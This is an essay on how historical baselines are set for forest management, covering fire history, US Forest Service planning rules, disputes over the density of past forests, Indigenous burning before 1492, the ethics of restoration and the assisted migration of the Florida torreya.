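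In 2001 William Baker and Donna Ehle argued that this and other problems had misled researchers, and that ponderosa pine forests might have burned once every 22 to 308 years rather than every 2 to 25. Calvin Farris and colleagues later compared fire scars on an Arizona mountain with maps of twentieth-century fires. The scars gave a good estimate of how much land had burned, which supports the method, at least where researchers sample many sites and account for area.

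All these records get thinner further back. Landres and colleagues add that rare, intense events leave longer-lasting traces, which can skew what remains.

### Ecological integrity in the 2012 planning rule

The US Forest Service must revise the plan for each national forest at least every 15 years. Under its 2012 planning rule, plans should "promote the ecological integrity" of the forests (eCFR, *Part 219—Planning*, 2012). An ecosystem has integrity under the rule when its dominant characteristics, such as composition, structure, function and connectivity, "occur within the natural range of variation" and it can withstand and recover from most natural and human disturbances.

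The definition therefore combines a comparison with the past and a test of resilience, and a forest can pass one and fail the other. A dense stand might be within its natural range but unable to regrow after a fire in today's climate. The Federal Register's *National Forest System Land Management Planning final rule* (2012) defines connectivity separately and includes links that let species shift their ranges over long distances as the climate changes, so a well-connected forest may gain species that take its composition outside the natural range.

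The rule gives no dates for that range. In its guidance, the agency tells planners to use a period before European influence, often several centuries long, and adds that the range is a tool for assessing integrity and need not be the target. An earlier planning regulation, 36 CFR 219.36, came closer to a counterfactual baseline. It defined the range as what one would expect under natural disturbance "in the current climatic period", without fire suppression or extensive commodity extraction.

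Under the 2012 rule, the official in charge of a plan decides which scientific information is the most accurate, reliable and relevant, and must explain the choice. If ecologists disagree about how dense a forest used to be, a forest supervisor has to decide whose estimate to use. The plan constrains individual projects fairly loosely. A timber sale can satisfy the plan's desired conditions by contributing to at least one of them, or by not ruling them out over the long term. If a sale conflicts with the plan, the official can amend the plan for that sale alone.

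The rule was still in force in July 2026, but the government has been changing related regulations. In April 2026, the Department of Agriculture completed new environmental review procedures that shorten public comment periods in some cases (Heller, 2026, *USDA advances fast-track rules for logging, forest thinning*). In October, the Forest Service issued final changes to how people can object to projects (Western Livestock Journal, 2026, *USFS finalizes rule to speed up forest projects*). Neither change alters the definition of integrity, but shorter comment periods give critics less time to dispute the reference conditions a project relies on.

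The U.S. Forest Service's *Special Areas; Roadless Area Conservation* (2026), proposed in August, would repeal a 2001 rule that bars most logging and road building on 58.5 million acres, partly on the grounds that forest plans already protect ecological integrity. Without the national rule, protection would depend more on what each plan treats as the natural range.

### The departure measure

To turn a reference into maps and budgets, federal agencies commonly calculate a forest's departure from it. Analysts divide a landscape into classes by the age and density of the trees, estimate what share of the land each class used to cover, and compare those shares with today's:

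**D = 100 − Σ min(rᵢ, cᵢ)**

Here rᵢ is the reference share of class i, in per cent, and cᵢ is its current share. The analyst takes the smaller of the two for each class, adds the results and subtracts the total from 100. A departure of 0 means the shares match exactly. The invented landscape below has a departure of 30 from one reference and 10 from another that contains more dense forest.

| Forest class | Current share | Open reference | Smaller share | Dense reference | Smaller share |
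|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 5 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Mature and open | 15 | 30 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Mature and dense | 80 | 50 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| **Total** | **100** | **100** | **70** | **100** | **90** |
| **Departure** | | | **30** | | **10** |

Departure is also the smallest share of the landscape that would have to change class to match the reference. If this forest covers 100,000 hectares, matching the open reference would require changing 30,000 of them, and matching the dense reference would require changing 10,000. Agencies often label any score up to 33 as low, so the forest could get the same label on a map under either reference, even though the amounts of work required would be very different.

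The departure formula compares the present with one set of shares, usually an average, and does not account for the historical range. LANDFIRE, the federal programme that maps departure nationally, takes its averages from models that simulate centuries of growth and fire, using rates that experts estimate from the literature. Suppose dense forest averaged 50 per cent of the landscape over those centuries, varied between 30 and 85 per cent, and covers 80 per cent today. The forest would be within its historical range but still have a departure score of 30. A high score is therefore a reason to investigate a forest, but not proof that it has left its historical range.

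### Two accounts of the nineteenth-century forest

The usual account holds that frequent, mild fires kept most dry western forests open, with large, widely spaced trees. Grazing then removed the grass that carried fire, the government began putting fires out, and young trees filled the gaps. William Baker and Mark Williams, of the University of Wyoming, challenged this account using notes from the General Land Office's nineteenth-century surveys of much of the West.

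The surveyors walked a grid of one-mile squares and set a marker every half mile. To help people find each marker again, they blazed two to four nearby trees and recorded the species, diameter and distance of each. Trees near a marker tend to be closer to it in a dense forest, so researchers can use the distances to estimate density. In the simplest case, with trees standing at random and the surveyor always picking the nearest, density equals 1/(4d²), where d is the average distance. An average of 5 metres implies 100 trees per hectare, and 2.5 metres implies 400. If the recorded distances are 10 per cent too short, the estimated density is 23 per cent too high.

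Baker and Williams used a more elaborate estimator of tree density. They estimated the area of ground closer to each marked tree than to any other tree, partly from the tree's size, and calculated density from those areas. They pooled data from several neighbouring markers, because a few trees every half mile are too small a sample on their own. They inferred past fires from tree sizes. Where small trees made up more than half of the total and large trees less than a fifth, they concluded that a severe fire had killed the earlier forest.

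A 2012 study reported that only 23 to 40 per cent of its study areas in Arizona, Colorado and Oregon were historically open, park-like forest. Elsewhere, it found denser forest and signs of more severe fire. It concluded that severe fires today are not unusual by historical standards.

Peter Fulé and colleagues replied in 2014 that size is a poor guide to age, since a small pine in the shade of others may be very old. A patch of small trees therefore doesn't show that a fire had recently cleared the ground. They also objected that Williams and Baker defined severe fire differently from the modern studies they used for comparison. Williams and Baker answered that their critics had misunderstood the method and overlooked other evidence of severe fire.

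The density estimates also conflicted with other historical records. For dry forests on the eastern side of Oregon's Cascade mountains, Baker estimated an average of 249 trees per hectare. Keala Hagmann and colleagues studied timber inventories from 1914 to 1922 for the former Klamath Reservation, in the same part of the state, and found about 60 per hectare. The inventories counted only trees at least 15 centimetres thick, a somewhat higher cut-off than in the surveys, but this seems unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. Baker and Chad Hanson argued in 2017 that early inventories missed many trees. Hagmann and colleagues replied that Baker and Hanson had misunderstood how the inventory crews worked.

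In 2017, Carrie Levine and colleagues tested the Baker and Williams estimator by simulating land surveys in six forest stands in California and Mexico where researchers had already mapped every tree. The true densities ranged from 159 to 784 trees per hectare, and the estimator overestimated them by a factor of 1.2 to 3.8. An older estimator that uses only distances was more accurate in every stand. Levine and colleagues traced much of the error to the weak relationship between the size of a tree and the ground around it.

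Baker and Williams replied in 2018 that this test had not reproduced their method and contained calculation errors, and Levine and colleagues defended their findings the following year. The 2018 reply cited 20 checks against modern forests and 53 comparisons with historical sources, and it widened the evidence to 11 landscapes covering about 1.9 million hectares. Mild fire dominated in some of these landscapes and severe fire in others, so the two sides disagree less in some places than the titles of their papers suggest.

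Hagmann and many co-authors reviewed the whole literature in 2021 and concluded that western forests have lost much of their former low- and moderate-severity fire and now contain more continuous fuel. They also listed published criticisms of the evidence that these forests were historically dense and burned severely. Baker, Hanson, Williams and Dominick DellaSala answered 37 of these criticisms in 2023. They accused the review of omitting early photographs and newspaper accounts, 7 charcoal records, at least 18 tree-ring reconstructions and 15 land-survey reconstructions, and called the result a "falsification of the scientific record".

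Levine's test deserves more weight than the number of studies on either side because it compared the estimator with forests whose density was known. The estimator performed best in stands that had gone a century without fire, so it is least reliable for the open forests in dispute. Much of the evidence for dense forest comes from this method, so counting each survey reconstruction separately overstates that evidence. The amount of severe fire is harder to estimate because fire scars record it poorly and a lower density estimate doesn't show that severe fires were absent. The safest reading is probably that most dry pine forests were fairly open, but that severe fire occurred in patches whose total area is uncertain.

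### Whether to thin and burn

The invented landscape shows what a manager risks by choosing the wrong reference. If a supervisor adopts the open reference and treats 30,000 hectares until the forest matches it, but the dense reference was correct, the work has done harm by raising the forest's real departure from 10 to 20. If the supervisor instead adopts the dense reference and the open one was correct, departure falls from 30 to 20. The forest has improved, but two-thirds of the necessary change remains. These calculations give every kind of change equal weight. Few ecologists would accept that, because a crew can thin a dense stand next year but large old trees take centuries to replace.

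The score also doesn't record how a stand changed class. A clear-cut and a burned area can both count as young forest, although fire leaves standing dead trees and logging removes them. Landres and colleagues report that some managers have used past fires and windstorms to justify timber targets. They caution that logging may have very different long-term effects from these disturbances. An agency that wanted to lower its departure score and sell timber would have good reason to favour clear-cutting.

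The two sides agree more about burning than about thinning. Baker wants more fire of every severity in dry forests, and his critics want to bring back frequent mild fire. Sean Parks and colleagues (2025) compared recent burns with records from more than 1,800 fire-scar sites across North America and found that most forests still burn less than they used to. Even in 2020, a notorious fire year, only 6 per cent of the sites burned, which was the average before 1880. They also found that fires today can be unusually severe, so their findings don't settle the argument over severity, but they do show that a forest can have too little fire overall and too much severe fire at the same time.

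The case for thinning near houses depends less on history. Kimberley Davis and colleagues (2024) combined results from many western conifer forests and found that thinning followed by prescribed burning reduced the severity of later wildfires by more than 60 per cent, while thinning alone reduced it much less. This finding is a reason to thin and burn around a town whatever the forest looked like in 1850. Historical evidence matters more in remote forest, where the main reason to cut trees is that there are supposedly too many.

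Public arguments often ignore that distinction. AP's *Trump administration moves ahead to end roadless rule on national forests* (2026) quotes Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins blaming "overgrown stands", among other things, for turning healthy land into tinderboxes. A stand can be overgrown only by comparison with some reference density. The evidence supports the description for many dry pine forests, and AP notes that scientists attribute worse fires partly to decades of fire suppression, along with climate change and less logging. But the proposal also covers the Tongass in Alaska, a coastal rainforest, where evidence from dry pine forests is of little use in determining the right number of trees.

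The U.S. Forest Service expects only modest changes in management. It estimates that existing plans and practical limits would allow logging on about 4.8 million acres of the affected land, 16 per cent of its forested area. About 9.8 million acres lie in the zone where houses meet wild land, and the agency can argue for thinning there without relying on a historical baseline.

### How the period and the area set the width of the range

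A longer period usually gives a wider range because it includes more droughts, large fires and shifts in climate. For a plan covering the interior Columbia River basin, analysts used the last 2,000 years because studies suggested that the vegetation had been roughly in balance with the climate and with Native American land use. Landres and colleagues warn that a period can be too long to be relevant if it includes a very different climate or set of species.

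The reference period's end date also matters. In much of Arizona, frequent fires stopped around 1880, so a period that runs to 1920 would include four decades in which young trees were already filling the gaps. Land surveys record only a single moment, so researchers often use differences among places to estimate how one place changed over time. This can mislead them if a drought or a wave of settlers' fires had recently affected the whole region.

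The historical range of variability narrows as the area considered grows. Michael Wimberly and colleagues simulated 3,000 years of fire in the Oregon Coast Range, a much wetter region than the pine country. Over 2.25 million hectares, old-growth forest generally covered between 25 and 75 per cent of the land, because forest was regrowing in some places while it burned in others. At the time of the study, old growth covered about 5 per cent of the whole region, clearly below its usual range. In an area of 40,000 hectares, the share ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, so a manager could have felled every old tree there and stayed within the range.

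The departure measure has a similar problem with small areas. A single stand belongs entirely to one class, so it can never match a reference that describes a mixture. Against the open reference, it scores 50 if it is dense, 70 if it is open and 80 if it is young. Analysts need an area large enough to include several fires and the forest growing back after them. That area may extend well beyond the land one manager controls.

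A historical range can't help managers choose between plans if every realistic plan falls inside it. Managers can sometimes narrow the range by assessing a larger area or by using common conditions instead of the most extreme ones. Landres and colleagues describe another option, "management variability", which keeps only the part of the range that managers can achieve and the public will tolerate. It makes sense to exclude fires that would burn a town, even if such fires used to happen, but excluding conditions that people won't accept makes the target depend partly on public preferences as well as the historical record.

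## The Americas before 1492: whether people belong in the baseline

Most historical baselines for American forests end at European settlement, when people had already lived on the continent for well over ten thousand years. A forest restored to its state in 1491 is partly their work if they changed the land a great deal, but close to what would have grown there without people if they changed it little. Scholars have argued for decades about how much they changed it, and the evidence supports different answers in different regions.

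### Denevan's case against an empty continent

In *The Pristine Myth* (1992), the geographer William Denevan argued against the belief that Columbus reached a thinly populated wilderness. Researchers in the 1930s and 1940s had estimated the population of the Americas in 1492 at 8 to 15 million. Denevan added up newer regional estimates and got 53.9 million, give or take about 20 per cent. The population then fell to 5.6 million by 1650, mostly because of diseases from the Old World. Even in 1750, the hemisphere held only about 16 million people of all origins.

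By 1492, people in the Americas had built a great deal. Denevan cited at least 600,000 hectares of terraces in the Peruvian Andes, about 500,000 hectares of abandoned raised fields in one Colombian river basin, and some 40,000 kilometres of Inca road. He thought fire had changed more land in North America than farming had. Regular burning kept many eastern forests open and grassy, and he cited a biologist's review that concluded most of the eastern prairies would have disappeared without it. He also noted evidence of severe erosion in central Mexico before the Spanish arrived, and did not claim that all these changes were good for the land.

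After the people died, much of the land became overgrown. Columbus's son described the Caribbean coast of Panama in 1502–03 as full of houses and fields, with few trees. In 1681 the traveller Lionel Wafer found most of it forested and unpopulated. In a later article, *After 1492 Nature Rebounds*, Denevan preferred "rebound" to "recovery" because the land did not necessarily return to its earlier state. He concluded that the human mark on the Americas was less visible in 1750 than in 1492. Most eyewitness accounts of American wilderness date from 1750 to 1850, so an ecologist who takes a reference from them may be describing land that had been growing over since its inhabitants died. The reference period that the US refuge agency once proposed, 800 to 1800, includes both the settled landscape and the overgrown one.

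Denevan's total supports his argument less well north of Mexico, where he places only 3.8 million of the 53.9 million people, or about one for every five square kilometres. He points out that population and impact do not always go together, and a small group can change a valley by burning it every few years. But the North American case then depends largely on fire, and it is often hard to tell whether people started a fire five centuries ago.

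### Cronon on wilderness and Vale on patchiness

In *The Trouble with Wilderness* (1995), the historian William Cronon traces the origins of the idea of an empty continent. He explains that English speakers in the eighteenth century used "wilderness" for desolate places that nobody would choose to visit. By the end of the nineteenth century, Romantic writers had taught people to look for God in wild mountains, and wealthy Americans were nostalgic for the frontier. The government created parks soon after the last Indian wars and kept the former inhabitants out, so tourists could imagine that they were seeing the land in its original state. In the 1990s, the Blackfeet still faced accusations of poaching in Glacier National Park, on land they had ceded on condition that they could keep hunting there.

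Cronon also objects to wilderness as a standard. If a place is natural only when people are absent, any human presence counts as damage, and the standard offers no guidance on how to live anywhere. He did not oppose protecting large areas of land. When a journal reprinted the essay with comments in 1996, the historian Samuel Hays replied that Cronon was criticizing an abstraction that had little to do with what wilderness campaigners valued. Cronon's history explains why people wanted to believe in an empty continent, but it can't establish how much people had changed a particular forest.

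The geographer Thomas Vale thought that scholars had replaced the myth of a pristine landscape with the myth of a humanized one. In *Pristine or Humanized?* (2002), he argues that people had altered some places heavily and left much of the American West alone. North of Tucson, Arizona, Hohokam farmers built about 42,000 piles of stones to hold moisture for agave plants, but the piles took up only 1.4 per cent of the area surveyed. Vale suspects that archaeologists' maps exaggerate human influence because they show the site and leave out the country around it.

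He accepts that fire could have had a much wider effect, depending on whether a lack of fuel or a lack of sparks kept a forest from burning more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forest needs eight years to grow enough fuel to burn. If lightning then ignites it after two years on average, fires come every 10 years, and people who try to burn it about once a year shorten the gap only to about 9. If lightning takes 50 years on average, the same people shorten the gap from 58 years to about 9. People therefore change the frequency of fire much more where sparks are scarce. They could still affect the first forest in other ways, since, as the fire historian Stephen Pyne notes, people set fires in different seasons from lightning.

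Experts can disagree about people's role even where a forest plainly depends on fire. Denevan thought Indigenous burning almost certainly created the longleaf pine forests of the American Southeast. Reed Noss and colleagues, quoted in The Wildlife News (2020), call it a myth that people set most of the early fires on the region's coastal plain, and give lightning a primary role.

### The Klamath Mountains

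The Karuk and Yurok peoples of north-western California burned land to encourage acorns, berries and basket materials, keep trails open and help hunters. Knight, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Land management explains major trends in forest structure and composition*, tested whether climate alone could explain 3,000 years of change in the forests around two small lakes in the region. They measured the pollen in dated layers of mud and calculated how much had settled each year. They then used measurements from modern forests to convert this into the weight of living trees per hectare. Charcoal in the mud and scars on old trees recorded past fires.

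| | Fish Lake | Lake Ogaromtoc |
|---|---|---|
| Median weight of living trees before colonization (tonnes per hectare) | 128 | 104 |
| Recent weight | Over 250 | Over 300 |
| Median gap between fires, 1700–1900 | 7 years | 12 years |

The forests are therefore at least twice as heavy as they used to be, and land surveys from the 1880s support the low earlier figures. This is strong evidence that frequent fire kept the forest open, but it does not show who lit the fires. To argue that people did, Knight and colleagues rely partly on the Little Ice Age, which was cool and wet there and lasted from about 1200 to 1900. Shade-tolerant trees such as Douglas fir should have become more common in that climate. Instead, charcoal increased at Fish Lake and the forest opened up, while the forest around Lake Ogaromtoc kept opening. Burning by the Karuk and Yurok, described in their accounts, would explain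 this, as would the population growth suggested by archaeological evidence.

The case for human burning is good but incomplete. Between 81 and 91 per cent of the scars formed late in the growing season or after it, which fits both autumn burning by people and lightning fires that spread down from the ridges. Fires continued until 1903 at one lake and 1911 at the other, even though the Indigenous population had fallen. Small lakes mainly record their own surroundings, and the researchers chose these two partly because people had long used them. Knight and colleagues also cite a study of the Sierra Nevada which found that climate was the main control on fire across the region. Both findings could be correct, because people can transform the woods near their villages without much affecting the average for a mountain range.

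Including people in the baseline doesn't give a single target either. Around Fish Lake, the trees weighed more than 150 tonnes per hectare two thousand years ago, stayed below 100 from about 450 to 1300, and rose above 150 again between 1550 and 1750. A manager who wants to restore what Knight and colleagues call the "Indigenous baseline" still has to choose which period to restore.

### Southern New England

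Oswald, Foster and colleagues (2020), in *Conservation implications of limited Native American impacts in pre-contact New England*, used similar methods and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They took mud from 21 lakes, and 13 of the records go back at least 9,600 years. If people had kept the land open with fire, charcoal and the pollen of grass and ragweed should have increased when the population did. The population peaked between 5,000 and 3,000 years ago and again between 1,500 and 500 years ago, but across the region neither charcoal nor open-land pollen rose with it. Both were high only during a dry period 10,000 to 8,000 years ago and after European farmers cleared the closed forest that had covered the region since that dry period.

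New England conservationists burn and cut vegetation to maintain grassland and heath, partly because they believe Indigenous people did so for millennia. Oswald and colleagues say that colonial farmers created most of these habitats. They advise managers who want the landscape of 1500 to let the trees mature, and those who want grassland, which supports many rare species, to use chainsaws, livestock and haymaking.

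Several groups of researchers objected. Christopher Roos argued that averaging the lake records hides local burning, and Marc Abrams and Gregory Nowacki argued that the region's oaks and pines depended on fire. Armstrong, Lepofsky and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating "Conservation Implications of Native American Impacts"*, accept the analysis of the lake mud but not the conclusions, because burning around a village or beneath a closed canopy might change which plants grew there without leaving a trace in a lake. They add that conservation agencies usually ignore Indigenous practices already, so there is hardly any need to advise giving them less weight.

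In their reply, Oswald and colleagues show the charcoal record for each lake separately. Charcoal peaks at 4 of 13 lakes during the first rise in population and at 2 of 21 during the second. Oswald and colleagues agree that people probably caused local fires. They also distrust colonists' descriptions of open, burned country, because contact had changed Native life well before the colonists arrived. In 1602, for example, an English expedition off Martha's Vineyard met Native people who were wearing European trousers and paddling a boat that had come from the Bay of Biscay.

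The finding about open land seems secure. These lakes clearly recorded open country before and after the long forested period, so they should have recorded it in between, although lake mud could easily miss a burned hectare. The evidence on fire beneath the trees is weaker. Oswald and colleagues scored each lake against its own long-term average, which would hide steady burning. They also report that charcoal levels were fairly high by North American standards, probably because of mild ground fires. Emily Russell's 1983 review found no strong evidence that people purposely burned large areas of the Northeast, but she still thought they had raised the number of fires above the few that lightning caused.

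### Amazonia

Denevan claimed that there were no virgin tropical forests in 1492. For Amazonia, he cited charcoal in the soil and patches of *terra preta*, a dark, fertile earth full of waste from old settlements. He also cited William Balée's estimate that people had shaped at least 11.8 per cent of the upland forest in the Brazilian Amazon, including stands of Brazil nut and palm.

In 2017 Carolina Levis and colleagues looked for this influence in living trees. They combined inventories of more than 1,000 forest plots with a map of archaeological sites, and identified 85 woody species that people had domesticated to some degree before Columbus. Twenty of these were among the 227 most common tree species in Amazonia, about five times as many as expected by chance. Domesticated species also tended to be more abundant near archaeological sites. People may have domesticated the twenty species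 because they were already common, so their abundance is ambiguous evidence of human influence. The pattern near archaeological sites is better evidence, but it doesn't show when the influence occurred.

Crystal McMichael, Dolores Piperno and others replied that Levis's group had underestimated the influence of the five centuries since 1492. Later settlers used many of the same riverbanks and the same trees, so a grove of Brazil nuts near an ancient village may owe more to those settlers than to the village. Levis's group then compared the two influences statistically and found that the older one was stronger.

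In 2021, Piperno, McMichael and colleagues reported on soil samples from forest away from the rivers in a remote part of north-eastern Peru. In plant remains covering 5,000 years, they found no sign of clearing or major crops, and no increase in useful palms. They did find charcoal from some burning between about 2,800 and 1,400 years ago. Unlike living trees, these samples provide direct evidence of the past, but they come from one small part of a forest that covers more than five million square kilometres. Taken together, the two sets of evidence most likely mean that people used the forest heavily near many rivers and settlements, and much more lightly in at least some of the areas between them.

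### A global estimate

Erle Ellis and colleagues extended the argument to the whole world in 2021. Using a computer reconstruction of past populations and land use, they estimated that people inhabited nearly three-quarters of the Earth's land 12,000 years ago, including more than 95 per cent of temperate woodland. From this they concluded that people had shaped this land, and that today's loss of species comes mostly from more intensive use of places already inhabited.

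There are reasons to doubt both the data and the inference. Nobody counted people 12,000 years ago, so the reconstruction has to distribute an estimated total across the map, and archaeologists have too few sites of that age to check most of it. Inferring that people shaped all the land they inhabited also puts hunters who occasionally crossed a rainforest in the same category as people who burned a valley every seven years. The Peruvian samples suggest that a forest can change very little over thousands of years in a region where people live. Ellis's estimate is good evidence that little of the world was empty, but much weaker evidence of how different the land would have been without people, which we need to know to set a baseline that excludes them.

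### Three meanings of naturalness in an oak woodland

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "natural", which can mean free from human influence, similar to a past state, or self-directed. A forest is self-directed if it now develops without anyone managing it, whatever its history. Woods that have regrown on abandoned New England farms are not free from human influence, but many are fairly natural in the other two senses, because they are returning to closed forest and nobody manages them. The US Wilderness Act of 1964 describes wilderness as "untrammeled by man". "Untrammeled" means unhindered, so the phrase is closest to self-directed, although people often read it as "untouched".

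In the Klamath, the three meanings conflict. A hypothetical example is an oak woodland that Karuk families burned about every ten years and visited for acorns. Firefighters have kept fire out for a century, and Douglas firs are growing up through the oaks and starting to shade them out. Knight and colleagues found the same shift around the lakes they studied. The woodland's manager has three main options.

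| Option | Free from human influence? | Like the woodland of 1800? | Self-directing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep putting fires out | No | Less so each decade | No |
| Withdraw and let lightning fires burn | Only from now on | Uncertain | Yes |
| Fell the firs and burn regularly | No | Yes, or nearly | No |

The first option depends on constant firefighting, though visitors may think it leaves the woodland alone. MacCleery writes in *When is a Landscape Natural* that keeping fire out of the Boundary Waters, a wilderness area in Minnesota, has doomed large stands of red and white pine, and that spruce and fir will replace them.

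If the manager withdraws instead, the woodland will develop without human direction, but fuel that has built up over a century may determine what happens next. Serra-Diaz and colleagues (2018) simulated the wider Klamath landscape in *Disequilibrium of fire-prone forests sets the stage for a rapid decline in conifer dominance* and estimated that about a third of it could change from conifer forest to shrubs and hardwoods as fires increase and conifers fail to regrow. The third option keeps the oaks only as long as people continue burning. A law that requires the manager to maintain "natural conditions" doesn't settle the choice unless it specifies which meaning of "natural" applies.

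### Whether restored nature is a fake

Suppose the manager restores the oak woodland so well that no ecologist could distinguish it from the original. In "Faking Nature" (1982), the Australian philosopher Robert Elliot argued that such a restoration could still lack some of the original's value, because the value of wild nature depends partly on its origin, just as a perfect forgery of a painting is worth less than the original because of where it came from. He was responding to the claim that mining does no lasting harm if the company restores the land afterwards. Eric Katz went further in "The Big Lie" (1992), arguing that restored land is an artefact designed for human purposes, and that calling it nature is a form of the same human domination that damaged it.

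Andrew Light replied that restoration is often more like repairing a damaged painting than forging a new one. He distinguished projects that make up for past harm from promises of restoration that excuse new harm, and thought Elliot's argument applied mainly to the promises. Steven Vogel challenged Katz's idea of an artefact, arguing that the things people make regularly behave in ways their makers didn't intend. A restored woodland does this as soon as unplanned seeds blow in and unplanned birds arrive.

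Elliot's argument works well against the mining company, because it explains why promising to rebuild a forest does not make destroying it harmless. It works less well against burning the oak woodland, because Karuk burning is part of that woodland's origin. If origin matters, Karuk people who resume burning there are continuing the woodland's history. Katz has a harder problem, because he must say either that the woodland of 1800 was already partly an artefact or that Karuk burning was natural in a way that other people's management is not. The second answer revives a view that Denevan criticized, in which Native Americans lived "as natural elements of the ecosphere" and barely changed it.

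Many Indigenous scholars reject the division between people and nature that Elliot and Katz rely on. The botanist Robin Wall Kimmerer, a member of the Citizen Potawatomi Nation, describes in *Braiding Sweetgrass* (2013) an experiment in which sweetgrass flourished where people harvested it and declined where they left it alone. Knight and colleagues quote a Karuk account that describes fire as central to a "duty of care for the whole world". On this view, people can damage a place by withdrawing from it, and Karuk and Yurok people describe today's crowded forest as degraded.

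Rejecting the division doesn't settle which human influences are good, since clear-cutting is also a human influence. The Karuk account distinguishes them by whether people are meeting their obligations to the place, which an outsider can't easily judge from a pollen count. That standard also varies from one people to another. In *Indigenous Conservation Practices Are Not a Monolith*, a response to the New England study, Leonard, Aldern and colleagues fault such research for not engaging Indigenous experts. Their group includes Shinnecock, Penobscot, Mashpee Wampanoag and Métis scholars.

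### Who may set the baseline

Anyone with the right training can estimate how many trees stood around a lake in 1500, but deciding whether to bring that forest back affects people who live there and may have rights to the land. If one purpose of an oak woodland is to provide acorns and basket materials, the people who gather them are also well placed to judge its condition. Karuk and Yurok staff co-wrote the Klamath study, which followed a Karuk policy on collaborative research that protects the tribe's intellectual property.

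Treaties and prior occupation give a tribe a claim to a say in forest policy whether or not its ancestors burned the forest, so its authority should not depend on proof that they transformed the land. Denevan notes that English colonists justified taking Native land partly by claiming that nobody had "subdued" it. By that reasoning, the charcoal records would strengthen the Karuk claim and weaken the Wampanoag one.

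California has begun to return some of this authority. A 2024 state law lets federally recognized tribes carry out cultural burns in their ancestral territory without the usual state permits, once they have reached an agreement with state and local officials. In February 2025 the Karuk Tribe became the first to sign one. But most Karuk territory is national forest, where the tribe still has to work with the US Forest Service.

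California law defines a cultural burn by its goals, which include subsistence, ceremony and biodiversity. The Karuk therefore don't have to show that a burn will restore the woodland to its condition in a particular year, and they can count the burn a success if it produces a good acorn crop.

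## The Florida torreya: moving species as the climate changes

Regular burning can keep an oak woodland open, but it can't stop the climate from becoming too warm for the oaks. Conservationists disagree about whether people should move species to cooler places outside their historical ranges, a practice called assisted migration. Williams and Dumroese (2013) write in *Growing Assisted Migration* that the idea was first proposed in 1985 and has received most of its attention since 2007. Much of that attention went to the Florida torreya, a small evergreen tree that volunteers have been planting hundreds of kilometres north of the only place it grows wild.

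### How the tree collapsed

The torreya, a conifer of the yew family, grows wild only on shady bluffs and in ravines along 35 kilometres of the Apalachicola River, in northern Florida and the edge of Georgia. *Estimating the magnitude of decline of the Florida torreya (Torreya taxifolia Arn.)* (Schwartz, Hermann and van Mantgem, 2000) used old descriptions of where the tree grew and how common it was to estimate that there had once been 300,000 to 650,000 of them. At least 98.5 per cent had gone by 2000, mostly because of disease in the 1950s and 1960s.

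In a status review for the US Fish and Wildlife Service, *Torreya taxifolia (Florida torreya) 5-Year Review*, Negrón-Ortiz (2026) estimates the wild population at about 861 trees. The 2020 review estimated around 750, but the higher figure doesn't mean that the tree is recovering, because surveyors have since found more than 300 previously unrecorded trees. Most of the survivors are sprouts from old stumps. Of 423 trees botanists measured, only 20 were taller than ten feet (three metres). The last known wild seedling died in 2022.

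A fungus called *Fusarium torreyae* now causes cankers that kill the trees' stems, but nobody has established what killed the trees in the 1950s. The cause matters to the argument for moving the species north. A cooler climate might help the trees resist disease if heat had weakened them, but if a newly arrived fungus killed healthy trees, moving the species could spread the fungus.

There is some evidence that heat plays a part. In 2018 Hurricane Michael stripped 80 to 90 per cent of the forest canopy across the torreya's range, and botanists followed 40 surviving trees for five years. Anderson (2026) reports in *New Research on the Survival of Florida's Most Imperiled Tree* that many grew faster in the extra light, but that warmer conditions were associated with more signs of disease. This is a correlation among 40 trees, and it can't explain a collapse that happened when the region had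 hardly warmed.

### Whether the north is part of its native range

The debate opened in 2004, when the last issue of the American conservation magazine Wild Earth printed one essay for moving the torreya and one against. The science writer Connie Barlow and the palaeoecologist Paul Martin wanted to plant it in the southern Appalachians. The ecologist Mark Schwartz, who later became the plan's best-known critic, wanted to leave it in Florida.

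Both sides thought the torreya had retreated south during the ice ages and had not spread back north. Barlow (2010), in *Paleoecology and the Assisted Migration Debate*, quotes her essay with Martin, which called northern Florida "peak-glacial range" and described planting the tree farther north as "repatriation of a once-native". Schwartz agreed that the torreya "might do well in a cooler climate" but did not think this justified moving it.

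In 2019 Barlow petitioned the Fish and Wildlife Service to reclassify the torreya from endangered to threatened. The Service refused in 2021, saying that habitat lost to glaciation was "out of the temporal scope" of its decision and that nobody had documented a native tree outside four counties in Florida and Georgia. This is consistent with the Service's earlier attempt to start its baseline for wildlife refuges in the year 800, partly to exclude the Pleistocene.

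The fossil evidence for Barlow's view is weaker than the agreement about ice ages suggests. The closest known fossil from North Carolina is of a related species from the middle of the Cretaceous, about 100 million years ago, and botanists can't reliably distinguish torreya pollen from that of several relatives. The tree plausibly grew in the Appalachians before the last ice age, but no one has found direct evidence that it did. Cold periods also took up most of the past million years, so if a species is native to wherever it spent most of that time, the torreya may be more native to Florida than to the Appalachians.

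Barlow can argue that the torreya could survive in the north even if the north isn't part of its native range, but the tree's official status depends on whether it is. Under the 1986 recovery plan, the Service can consider reclassifying the torreya once there are five reproducing populations in secure parts of its native range, and removing it from the list once there are 15 self-sustaining populations in separate ravine systems. Healthy trees in North Carolina would not count towards either target, however many there were.

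### What the volunteers did

Barlow's network, the Torreya Guardians, planted 31 seedlings near Waynesville, North Carolina, in 2008. By 2018 it had given seeds or seedlings to private planters in 12 states, according to its *Volunteers for Assisted Migration & Rewilding*. The volunteers did not need government permission, because they planted privately grown stock on private land. Their trees in Ohio began producing seed in 2017.

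Older plantings had already shown that the torreya tolerates a colder climate. The Biltmore Estate in Asheville, North Carolina, planted torreyas in the 1890s and again in 1939. Trees and Shrubs Online, a botanical reference, reports that they have grown up to 15 metres tall and produced many seedlings. Torreya Guardians' *Rewilding Torreya taxifolia* describes another grove, at Highlands, where squirrels have slowly spread the seeds for about 90 years.

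In 2010, the Fish and Wildlife Service asked its torreya advisers whether to try an official planting in the north. They voted it down, and Torreya Guardians' *Comments on Endangered Species Act Regulations 2018* (2018) says the only two votes in favour came from the group's own members.

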